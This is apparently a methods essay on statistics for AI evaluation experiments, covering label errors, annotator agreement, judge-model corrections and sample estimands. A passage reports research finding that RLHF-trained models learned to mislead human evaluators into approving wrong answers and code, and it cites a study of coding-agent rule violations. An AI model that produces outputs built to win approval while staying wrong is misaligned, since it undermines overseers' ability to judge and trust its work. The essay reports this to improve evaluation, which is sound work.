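Early exits can also make later steps look less important than they are. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) tracked early-exit confidence through solutions by three open models. Confidence in the final answer usually rose most of the way at a single sentence, often long before the reasoning ended. The paper calls the steps after that sentence "epiphenomenal", meaning they have little or no influence on the answer.

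To test this, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in AIME solutions by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the decisive sentence, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed numbers up to and including that sentence. When they changed half of the numbers, it stayed the same in 72% and 27% of runs. The later steps matter less, but changing half of their numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs. The test also measured only whether the later steps were necessary when the earlier ones were intact. If the earlier steps had been wrong, a later check could still have corrected the answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) makes a related point about stopping models early to save computation. It argues that getting the same answer from repeated early exits shows that the answer has persisted, not that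 the model has finished reasoning.

Small changes to numbers can also miss an effect because the correct answer may stay the same. For example, changing 419,430 to 419,433 leaves the number of binary digits at 19. A model that used the altered number correctly would still give the same answer, so the step could score near zero.

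## How do mistakes in manual labels distort the effect?

The formulas so far treat every outcome as known. But the team with the 50 maths problems wants to know whether each solution is valid. A computer can check a numerical answer, but a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people grade more than 5,000 proofs by the leading models of the time. On problems with a checkable final answer, requiring a correct proof as well lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30% and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8%.

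Software can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but a person has to check one written in ordinary prose. A person usually also has to judge whether a model deceived a user, or whether its reasoning supports its answer. Mistakes in these judgements change the estimated effect.

### Equal error rates shrink the effect

Two numbers describe a labeller's accuracy. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of valid solutions that the labeller marks valid, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of invalid solutions that the labeller marks invalid. If the true share of valid solutions is p, the share marked valid is

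q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both conditions, the term (1 − Sp) cancels when the team subtracts one share from the other:

q(T) − q(C) = (Se + Sp − 1) × (p(T) − p(C))

If the labeller's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the measured effect is 0.8 times the true effect. A control rate of 0.40 is measured as 0.42 and a treated rate of 0.52 as 0.516, so a true effect of +0.12 shrinks to +0.096. If the labeller tossed a fair coin instead, the factor would be zero, and the measured effect would be zero on average whatever the true effect.

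Label errors also add noise, because a mistake on one of two matching runs creates a false discordant pair. Suppose the true results have the same proportions as the team's table, and labellers err independently and equally often on valid and invalid solutions:

| Label error rate | Apparent effect | Discordant pairs expected in 50 | Problems needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.120 | 12 | 123 |
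| 2% | +0.115 | 13 | 146 |
| 5% | +0.108 | 14 | 187 |
| 10% | +0.096 | 17 | 276 |

An error rate of 10% takes away only a fifth of the effect but more than doubles the number of problems the team needs.

A team that knows the sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) of its labels can divide the apparent effect by Se + Sp − 1. This removes the shrinkage but enlarges the standard error by the same factor, so the result doesn't become more significant. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) applies the correction to a trial of sildenafil (Viagra), where a questionnaire score decided who counted as a success. With a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88, the effect rose from 34 to about 40 percentage points.

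The correction failed on another outcome from the same trial. An earlier validation study had put the sensitivity at 0.74, so even if the drug worked for everyone, only about 74% of the men taking it should have been counted as successes, but 76% were. The formula therefore returned 116.5 successes among 112 men. Error rates from one study may not apply to the data in another.

### Unequal error rates can create an effect

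If the instruction does nothing, p is the same in both conditions, and the apparent effect is

q(T) − q(C) = p × (Se(T) − Se(C)) + (1 − p) × (Sp(C) − Sp(T))

Suppose 40% of solutions are valid with or without the instruction and the labellers' sensitivity is equal in both conditions, but their specificity is 0.95 in control and 0.85 under treatment. The apparent effect is 0.60 × 0.10 = +0.06, although the true effect is zero. With 50 problems, each condition has 30 invalid solutions, and the labellers accept on average 1.5 of them in control and 4.5 under treatment. Sampling error would probably hide a difference this small. With 1,000 problems, the difference would usually be statistically significant, so a larger study makes the false effect more convincing.

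Unequal errors can also hide a real effect. Suppose the instruction raises the success rate from 0.40 to 0.52, and specificity is 0.95 with and without the instruction. If labellers find more trivial faults in longer solutions, so that sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.75 under treatment, the apparent success rates are 0.410 without the instruction and 0.414 with it.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) describes two ways that error rates can come to differ between conditions in randomised experiments. The person judging the outcome may know who got the treatment, or the treatment may make the outcome easier or harder to detect. Both could affect the team's labels. A solution that ends with "Let me check this" reveals its condition even if the labeller never sees the prompt, and the labeller may trust it more for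 that reason. The check also makes the solution longer and more confident, which could make a flaw harder to spot even for a labeller who doesn't know there are two conditions.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a large effect of the latter kind. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, usually with an automatic stand-in for the people. Wen and colleagues applied it to small models that answered questions about long texts or wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and didn't know whether the output came from before or after the training:

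| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. On programming, the evaluators' specificity fell from 0.70 to 0.52, although they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Anyone who used approval as the outcome would have reported a substantial benefit, but most of it would have been label error. Blinding didn't prevent these errors, though experts without a time limit might have made fewer.

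Blinding is still worthwhile. In medicine, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessment exaggerates effects on subjective yes-or-no outcomes. Odds ratios from unblinded assessment averaged 0.64 times those from blinded assessment, and a lower odds ratio means a larger apparent benefit. For objective and subjective outcomes pooled together, the figure was 1.01. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also finds that unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits, and treats comparisons within a single trial as more reliable than comparisons between trials. I expect the validity of a prose proof to behave more like a subjective outcome than like a death or a blood test, because labellers have to decide how large a gap in the argument is acceptable.

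Software can also mislabel one group more often than another, and hand labels can expose this. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step of a model's reasoning, cut the text off there, and had the model continue. Software then classified whether the model silently ignored the error, corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. Two people relabelled 500 of the 21,238 continuations and found 18 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, where the model's answer was right but the software had misread it. In the randomly chosen part of the sample, relabelling reduced the share that followed the error from 11 of 25 to 6 of 25 on BBH, but only from 5 of 27 to 4 of 27 on MMLU. The gap between the two sets of tasks fell from about 25 points to 9. These counts are very small, but they indicate that the software's mistakes were concentrated in BBH and so inflated the difference.

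### What agreement shows

Most papers report how often two labellers agree, rather than sensitivity or specificity, because nobody knows the true labels. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes agreement with another labeller, often called reliability, from agreement with a gold standard, called validity. Researchers estimating the effect need to know the labels' validity, but they can usually measure only reliability.

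In a typical case, Bao and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning and answer fail to match. They used software to check the addition and multiplication problems and checked the other four tasks by hand. Two of the authors examined 200 instances per task and agreed on 96% of the 100 instances that both labelled.

Suppose each checker errs at rate e, independently of the other and equally often on correct and incorrect reasoning. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

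0.96 = (1 − e)² + e², so e ≈ 0.02

With only four disagreements in 100, the 95% interval for the error rate e runs from about 0.8% to 5.2%. An error rate of 2% would produce about four false mismatches in 200 instances. That would hardly matter for GPT-3.5 on ProofWriter, where the checkers found 56 mismatches, but label error alone could explain the two they found for GPT-4 on LogiQA.

The calculation can't detect mistakes that both labellers make. If 10% of invalid solutions contain a flaw too subtle for either labeller to see, the two could agree every time and still have a specificity of 0.90. Labellers can also make the same mistakes because they share a criterion. Bao and colleagues counted reasoning as incorrect if it contained a fallacy or a factual error, or if it failed to reach the correct answer, so reasoning that leads to a wrong answer is nearly always incorrect by definition.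 On the hand-checked tasks, correct reasoning preceded a wrong answer in at most 1% of instances, compared with 44% for GPT-3.5 on multiplication, where software did the checking. They attribute the difference to the final step, which they say is much easier in the hand-checked tasks. That may be right, but the criterion would push the figure towards zero anyway, and two labellers who applied it faithfully would agree.

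Judges may also make one kind of error more often than the other. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about 10% of their proofs. The judges agreed on 90.4%, which gives an error rate of 5% by the same formula. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a flaw. By my arithmetic, judges who never reject a correct proof but miss the flaw in about 8% of incorrect ones would agree equally often. Such judges are most likely to miss flaws when a treatment makes incorrect proofs look better.

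Annotators can agree closely with each other without their labels being accurate. Jia and Mu's annotators agreed on 97.4% of the 500 continuations, but their joint labels matched the labels used in the main analysis on only 76.0%. Most of the difference came from continuations that a judge model had classed as self-correction, but where the annotators saw no sign that the model that wrote them had detected the error.

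### Cohen's kappa

Two labellers who both mark nearly everything valid will agree often, even if neither reads the solutions. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and Pe is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

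Suppose two people label the team's 100 solutions, each marks 46 valid, and they agree on 96. Then Pe = 0.46² + 0.54² = 0.503 and kappa is 0.92. They also check the solutions for invented theorems, and each flags two, with none in common. They again agree on 96, but Pe = 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.961 and kappa is −0.02. If each had flagged three solutions, with one in common, agreement would still be 96% but kappa would be 0.31.

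Low kappa despite high raw agreement is often called a paradox. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a paper on coding agents, compared a judge model, Gemini-3-Flash, with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for file-reading violations, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds of violation, even though raw agreement was high. The paper attributes the low values to rarity, which "mechanically" deflates kappa.

That's true, but I don't think it makes the low values harmless. For a rare event, a negative kappa usually means that the two labellers never flagged the same run. The 96% agreement on invented theorems comes entirely from solutions that neither labeller flagged, so it doesn't show whether either of them can recognise the failure. Kappa is a poor summary here because one shared flag changes it so much. The team should report the full two-by-two table, or at least how many of the flagged solutions both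 labellers flagged.

### A labelling protocol

The team should write its criteria before anyone sees the results, include examples of borderline cases, and try the criteria on spare solutions first. Small differences in wording can change the labels a lot. Jia and Mu gave a judge model four versions of its instructions, and among continuations that didn't end in a wrong answer, the share labelled "silently ignored the error" ranged from 4% to 89%. Dekoninck and colleagues ran a pilot on about 300 proofs, had two judges grade around 35% of them, and rewrote the guidelines where the judges had read them differently. They also let judges abstain or mark a grade as uncertain.

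Next, the team should remove the prompt and any condition labels, and shuffle the solutions. If a labeller did all the control solutions first and then grew tired or more lenient, the change would look like a treatment effect. Each labeller should get the same number of solutions from each condition, so that one person's strictness affects both averages equally. The team can also check the blinding by asking labellers afterwards to guess the condition of each solution, since it has failed if they guess better than chance.

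Two people who don't know which condition each solution came from should independently label at least some of the solutions, and a third who doesn't know either should settle disagreements. Jia and Mu followed most of this procedure by having their annotators work from separately shuffled files that hid the existing labels. But they settled 12 disagreements in favour of whichever annotator matched the paper's own label, which could have raised the reported agreement with those labels by up to 2.4 points.

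*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used a similar protocol on a very small sample. Eleven models attempted the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times each, giving 264 solutions. Four experienced judges practised on three older problems, and two of them independently graded each solution against a written scheme worth seven points per problem. The solutions were anonymous, but five models were added after the initial grading, and the judges could partly tell which these were. These five included the four top scorers, which averaged 8.0 to 12.6 points out of 42. No other model averaged more than 2.0, so generous grading is unlikely to explain the gap, though it would be a serious worry if the gap were only two points.

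METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) checks manual labels by including items whose correct label is already known. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source software review 296 code changes written by AI, without telling them the source. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

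The 47 human changes give an estimated sensitivity of 68%, and dividing by that alone assumes that specificity is 1. If maintainers wrongly approved 5% of bad changes, the corrected rate would be (0.34 − 0.05)/(0.68 + 0.95 − 1) = 46%. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 80%, so even with a specificity of 1, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR notes that its error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes or guessed which code came from AI. METR found that they became neither harsher nor more lenient as they saw more attempts at the same issue.

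The team could plant solutions known to be valid or invalid in the same way. It would need some in the style of each condition, since the danger is that error rates differ between conditions.

### Problems, runs or second labels?

Second labels use up time that could go to new problems. With K runs per condition and L independent labels per run, the squared standard error from the earlier section gains a term:

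SE² = (ω² + (σ²(T) + σ²(C))/K + λ²/(K × L)) / n

Here λ² is the variance that label errors add to a single difference. With an error rate of 10%, and after correcting for shrinkage, it is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9/0.8² = 0.28, which is more than the 0.2256 from everything else. For a budget of 500 labels, the corrected effect has these standard errors:

| Problems | Runs per condition | Labels per run | Consistent model | Variable model |
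|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 125 | 2 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.046 |
| 125 | 1 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.048 |

New problems are still the best use of the budget if they are free. When problems are scarce, and ignoring the compute needed for a new run, labelling a new run is at least as good as relabelling an old one, because a second label reduces only the last term.

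By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, for a fixed budget, fewer items with as many as 100 human ratings each can give more reproducible comparisons between models. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also finds that some measures work best with 40 to 100 ratings per item. The difference probably arises because estimating the spread of people's ratings of one item takes many ratings of that item, whereas estimating an average effect needs only labels that are right on average.

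The formula covers only random error, though, and the team also needs a rough estimate of its label errors. It could use 420 labels on 210 problems and the other 80 to label some of those solutions a second time, half from each condition. The standard error would rise only from 0.045 to 0.049. The second labels would give a rough error rate and might show that labellers disagree much more often about treated solutions, which adding new problems would not show.

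## Can machine labels supplement a small set of manual ones?

The team with the 50 maths problems could have a judge model (a language model that labels outcomes in place of a person) read the solutions. Suppose the team runs 1,000 more problems from the same source in both conditions, and the judge's labels give an average difference of +0.15. If these differences vary as much as those from the manual labels, the paired formula gives a standard error of √(0.2256/1,000) = 0.015 and a 95% interval from +0.12 to +0.18.

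That interval is for the effect on the judge's labels, which may differ from the effect on validity. If the judge overrates solutions that end with a check, adding more problems will narrow the interval but won't remove the resulting bias.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, measured how often this happens with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They used two judges on three pairs of models and calculated 90% intervals for the share of votes each model won. In three of the six combinations, the intervals from raw judge labels never contained the true share.

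Judge models that agree well with people can still produce false positives. Arawjo took 860 essays on four topics, to which trained raters had given similar scores (p = 0.47). The average score from six judge models differed between topics (p = 0.0002), although its weighted kappa with the raters, on a random sample, was a respectable 0.66. In simulations with graded scores, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that an erratic judge's noise hides a small bias that would be statistically significant with a more consistent judge.

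### Using manual labels to correct the judge

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that keeps the large machine-labelled sample but uses manual labels to estimate and remove the judge's bias. Let d(i) be the manual difference on problem i, and m(i) the machine difference on the same problem. With n hand-labelled problems and N others, the estimate is

(average of m over the N problems) + (average of d − m over the n problems)

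If both sets are random samples from the same population, the expected value of the estimate is E[m] + E[d] − E[m] = E[d], the effect the team would get by labelling everything by hand. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that this holds however bad the judge is. But the two E[m] terms cancel only because the samples are random. If the team hand-labelled the shortest solutions, where the judge may make fewer mistakes, the correction would be too small.

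Suppose the judge also labels the original 100 solutions and disagrees with the people on four of them, each from a different problem. Three of these errors raise the machine difference by 1 and one lowers it by 1, so the judge's average on the 50 problems is +0.16 instead of +0.12. The correction is −0.04 and the corrected effect is 0.15 − 0.04 = +0.11.

The two averages come from separate problems, so their variances add:

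SE² = Var(m)/N + Var(d − m)/n = 0.2256/1,000 + 0.08/50

The standard error is 0.043, compared with 0.067 from the manual labels alone, and the interval runs from +0.03 to +0.19. The team would have had to label about 124 problems by hand for the same precision, roughly the number it needed for 80% power.

Nearly all the remaining error comes from the correction, so unlimited machine labels would lower the standard error only to 0.040, while hand-labelling another 50 problems would lower it to 0.032.

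The 0.08 is uncertain because it depends on four disagreements in 100 solutions, which are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 10%. At 10%, the judge would hardly help. The method also treats the manual labels as correct. If the treated solutions mislead the labellers, as the trained models' answers misled the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, the corrected estimate will have the labellers' bias.

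### When the judge is too poor to help

The correction adds noise of its own, and with a poor judge it adds more than the extra problems remove. These figures assume that the judge makes mistakes at random, equally often on valid and invalid solutions:

| Labels the judge gets wrong | Standard error, full correction | Best weight | Standard error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.043 | 0.74 | 0.038 |
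| 10% | 0.064 | 0.53 | 0.051 |
| 20% | 0.087 | 0.32 | 0.060 |
| 50% | 0.123 | 0 | 0.067 |

The full correction is worse than ignoring the judge when the judge's error rate is above about 11%. The threshold is this low because few problems have a real difference between their two solutions, so the false differences that label errors create matter a lot. A judge that makes the same mistake on both solutions to a problem does less harm, since the mistakes cancel.

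The last two columns use a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which gives the machine labels a weight λ:

(average of d over the n problems) + λ × (average of m over the N problems − average of m over the n problems)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The variance is smallest when

λ = Cov(d, m) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(m))

If the judge labels at random, the covariance is zero and the team is left with its manual estimate. With the best weight, a poor judge can't make the estimate worse than the manual one.

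In practice the team has to estimate the weight from the same few manual labels. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for normally distributed data, using the estimated weight improves on manual labels alone only if the correlation between manual and machine values exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of manual labels. The threshold is 0.14 with 50 labels, which most usable judges should reach, but 0.35 with ten.

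The usual intervals are also too narrow, because they leave out the error in the weight. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the manual labels alone. An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the weight on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. This raises the minimum correlation, to about 0.21 with 50 labels.

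Eyre and Madras (*Regression for the Mean*, 2024) found similar failures when estimating how often language models refuse a request. They combined a few manual labels with 1,000 machine labels. For some models the tuned method had about 30% less error than manual labels alone, but for others it had 20% more. They then shrank the weight towards zero by adding a constant to Var(m) in the formula. Where the ordinary tuned method had failed, this version had about 10% less error than manual labels alone.

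Arawjo recommends at least 30 manual labels per condition and does not calculate a corrected result with fewer than 15. Arawjo also suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and giving up on the judge below 0.2, where ρ² is the squared correlation between manual and machine values. For a paired effect, this is the squared correlation between the two sets of differences. In the table, ρ² is 0.71 for the judge with 4% errors, 0.45 for the one with 10% and 0.20 for the one with 20%, which is therefore barely worth using for this experiment.

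The gains near the recommended minimum are modest. With 30 manual labels, 300 judge scores and ρ² = 0.4, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 47 manual labels. In the essay example, the correction removed the false difference between topics (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of hand-scored essays, the correction led to a false finding in 3.7% of them, the same rate as using the manual scores alone.

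On the Chatbot Arena votes, the correction made the intervals valid but apparently no more precise than intervals from the human votes alone. With 41 to 49 human votes per pair of models, the tuned method's 90% intervals had close to the right coverage and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The ordinary formula for a share near one half gives a width of 0.24 to 0.26 from the same votes without a judge, a comparison Chen and colleagues didn't include. Their judges were poor, with sensitivity and specificity that summed to 1.14 to 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect.

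### Each condition needs its own manual labels

The previous section corrected an effect by dividing it by Se + Sp − 1. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same idea to judge models. If the judge marks a share q of solutions valid, the corrected share is

(q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples it is never more precise than the original prediction-powered method. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

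With this correction, a team could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every condition, but it fails when the error rates depend on the treatment. In an earlier example, the instruction had no effect, but a specificity of 0.95 in control and 0.85 under treatment produced a false effect of +0.06. If sensitivity is 0.95 and the team reuses the control error rates, it divides the raw difference by 0.90 and reports +0.067. Correcting with shared error rates only rescales the raw difference, so it can't remove a false effect or fix a wrong sign.

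Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how bad this can get. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged them. The table gives the estimated difference in accuracy, Gemma minus Qwen, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Biology (true difference +0.048) | Maths (true difference +0.003) |
|---|---|---|
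| Raw judge labels | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
| Shared error rates | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Separate error rates | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate labels | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

In biology, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using the same error rates to correct both models' results made an already wrong estimate much worse. In maths, the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction still produced a clear difference when there was almost none. Checking that the error rates look similar therefore gives little protection against this mistake.

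In biology, even the prediction-powered interval missed the true difference. For Gemma, the judge was so poor that the estimate depended almost entirely on the hand-labelled questions, and an unlucky sample of those could explain the miss. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a method that gives a better answer.

The prediction-powered correction handles errors that depend on the treatment because it measures them in each condition:

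average of (d − m) = (manual − machine success rate under treatment) − (manual − machine success rate in control)

The team needs manual labels for both solutions to each of its 50 problems, because manual labels for the control solutions alone would not show whether the added check misleads the judge.

Arawjo gives a simulated example with a judge that favours long answers. An instruction to write plainly improves the answers by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens them, and these effects on the judge's score almost cancel. In one run with 60 items, the raw difference in the judge's scores was −0.08. Hand-scoring 15 of the items in both conditions changed the estimate to +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the manual scores was 0.83, which would have reassured most researchers.

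### Choosing what to label by hand

A simple random sample can waste effort, since the team learns more about the effect from problems where something changed. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced *design-based supervised learning*, which lets researchers label some items with a higher probability than others as long as they know the probabilities. Applied to the team's data, it averages this quantity over all the problems:

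m(i) + (R(i)/π(i)) × (d(i) − m(i))

R(i) is 1 if people labelled problem i and 0 otherwise, and π(i) is the probability that they label it. In the full method, m(i) can be the output of a model fitted to predict the manual labels from the judge's label and other features. If π(i) is the same for every problem, the result is essentially prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the judge reports a changed outcome on 252 of the 1,050 problems, and the team hand-labels 25 of those and 25 of the other 798. Each judge error found in the first sample then counts as about 10 errors, and each one found in the second counts as about 32, so a single missed gain in the second sample would move the estimate by 0.03.

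Large weights like these may explain why design-based supervised learning sometimes gave anomalous estimates in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), though it usually had less error than prediction-powered inference with the same number of expert labels. The researchers couldn't predict which datasets would produce the anomalies, even from how well the experts and the language model agreed.

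The team should fix the probabilities before seeing any manual labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier outcomes, although newer versions allow it to. The team also shouldn't adjust the judge's prompt using the 50 problems that will later correct it. The judge would then do better on those problems than on the other 1,000, and the correction would be too small. Arawjo recommends using separate labelled examples to adjust the prompt.

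### Could the judge's labels be enough?

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examines when a language model can replace the people in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product. The outcomes in the paper are human behaviour, such as whether a reader clicks on a headline, which the model predicts. In the team's experiment, the outcome is whether a model's solution is valid, and the judge replaces only the labeller. The paper's results on how well models imitate people therefore don't apply here, but two of its conditions do.

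*Surrogacy* would require that treated and control solutions to similar problems are equally likely to be valid when they have the same machine label. *Comparability* would require that machine labels relate to validity in the same way in the hand-labelled sample and in the data where the team applies that relation. If both held, the team could learn from one hand-labelled sample how often accepted and rejected solutions are valid, then estimate the effect from machine labels without further manual labelling.

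Surrogacy can fail even if the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and the instruction raises the true success rate from 0.40 to 0.52. Of the solutions the judge accepts, 86% are valid in control and 91% under treatment, because more of the treated solutions are valid to begin with. A conversion that ignores the condition would give an estimated effect of +0.077 instead of +0.12.

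Persson and colleagues find the same kind of shrinkage when the model's answers are noisy, and reduce it by averaging several answers per person. Averaging several verdicts from the judge would likewise remove mistakes that vary between verdicts, but not mistakes the judge makes every time.

They also propose testing whether the converted labels are right on average within each condition. In this example, the labels would be too low by 0.02 under treatment and too high by 0.02 in control, and a test on 50 problems would rarely detect errors that small. Passing the test with one treatment also doesn't show that surrogacy holds for another. A new instruction could change the solutions in ways that cause the judge to make different errors, and the team could detect this only by labelling some of the new solutions by hand.

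## Which problems does the average describe?

The team's +0.12 can estimate either the average effect on the 50 problems it tested or the average effect in the population of problems they represent. *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference* (2017) calls these the *sample average treatment effect* and the *population average treatment effect*. The estimate is the same for both, but the standard error is larger for the population effect because the instruction might have a different effect on other problems.

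Suppose the team picked its n problems at random from a bank of N. In the notation used earlier for problems and runs,

SE² = (ω² × (1 − n/N) + (σ²(T) + σ²(C))/K) / n

If the bank holds only the 50 problems, 1 − n/N is zero and all the error comes from variation between runs. If the bank is very large, 1 − n/N is close to 1 and the formula is the one the team has used so far.

| Model | Runs per problem in each condition | Standard error, these 50 problems | Standard error, large population |
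|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 1 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Variable | 1 | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| Variable | 10 | 0.020 | 0.027 |

If the model is consistent, the team knows that the effect on its 50 problems is exactly +0.12, but it knows the population effect only to within about 0.13 either way.

Medical researchers usually can't separate these errors, because each patient gets only one treatment. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) explains that methods designed for a population typically give conservative intervals, at least as wide as needed, for the people in the trial. With repeated runs, a team can estimate ω² and calculate the right interval for either target. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, shows that the choice of target can change a conclusion. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science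 benchmark, but not on the wider population of questions.

The sample effect is the right target when researchers care only about the problems in the sample. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a list of famous open problems. Most researchers want to draw conclusions about other problems, so they need the population effect.

Neither standard error accounts for kinds of problems missing from the sample. If the 50 are all competition problems with numerical answers, the interval does not apply to the instruction's effect on long proofs. Survey researchers call this coverage error. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech, which would produce precise but incomplete estimates.

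### The imagined population

Miller assumes that a benchmark's questions are random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. This assumption justifies the standard errors and sample-size formulas in the earlier sections, and lets a researcher draw conclusions about a skill instead of a list of questions.

Nobody drew the questions at random from a larger population. People wrote them or took them from exams, and threw out those that seemed too easy or unclear. *On mitigating the analytical limitations of finely stratified experiments* (2017) describes the population as something researchers "postulate". It could be defined as all the questions the same people might have produced in the same way. The standard error would then have a clear meaning, but nobody may care about that population.

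The team could avoid the problem by sampling from a real list, such as all the maths problems users submitted last month. If it can't, it can at least adjust for known differences. Suppose 20 of its 50 problems are algebra, with an average effect of +0.20, and the other 30 have an average effect of +0.067. If algebra makes up 70% of what users ask, the reweighted effect is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.067 = +0.16. The standard error rises from 0.067 to about 0.079, and the result still assumes that the 20 algebra problems resemble the users' algebra problems.

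Any average over several kinds of question involves a choice of weights. In *HiBayES*, which describes a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) report that the older Anthropic model Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. Weighting every question equally gives an average of 78%, while weighting the two subjects equally gives about 66%. These figures describe different mixtures of questions, although Luettgau and colleagues say the first overstates overall performance.

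### Keeping only the problems in the middle

Researchers often discard problems that a model always or never solves, because those problems are unlikely to show a gain. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps items that the model passes about half the time, and Okita tested CIKA on problems that the model solved 10% to 50% of the time. Selecting such problems makes an effect easier to detect, but it also changes the estimand to the average effect on the selected problems.

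In the variable-model example, the instruction helps with only 24 of the 50 problems, raising the success rate on those from 25% to 50%. This average effect of +0.25 is about twice the average effect on all 50, which is +0.12. Multiplying +0.25 by 24/50 gives +0.12 only because the instruction has no effect on the other 26. A team that discarded those 26 wouldn't know this, and would miss any drop in success on problems the model normally solves.

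In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied what a model forgets when it trains on its own answers. They kept only 1,163 of 10,999 problems, choosing those near the boundary between solved and unsolved, and warn that their counts are therefore not a forgetting rate for ordinary problems.

### Regression to the mean

A worse error is to use the same runs both to pick the hard problems and as the control. In the team's original results, the model failed 30 problems in control and solved 9 of them under treatment, so the instruction appears to raise success on "hard" problems from 0% to 30%. It also appears to lower success on the 20 "easy" problems from 100% to 85%.

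For the variable model, both figures are misleading. It solves 24 of the problems a quarter of the time, so in the first control run it would on average solve 6 of them and fail 18. The "hard" group would then contain those 18, which it failed partly by chance, and the 12 problems it never solves. If the team reran the group without the instruction, the model would solve about 4.5 of the 18. This movement back towards the average is called regression to the mean.

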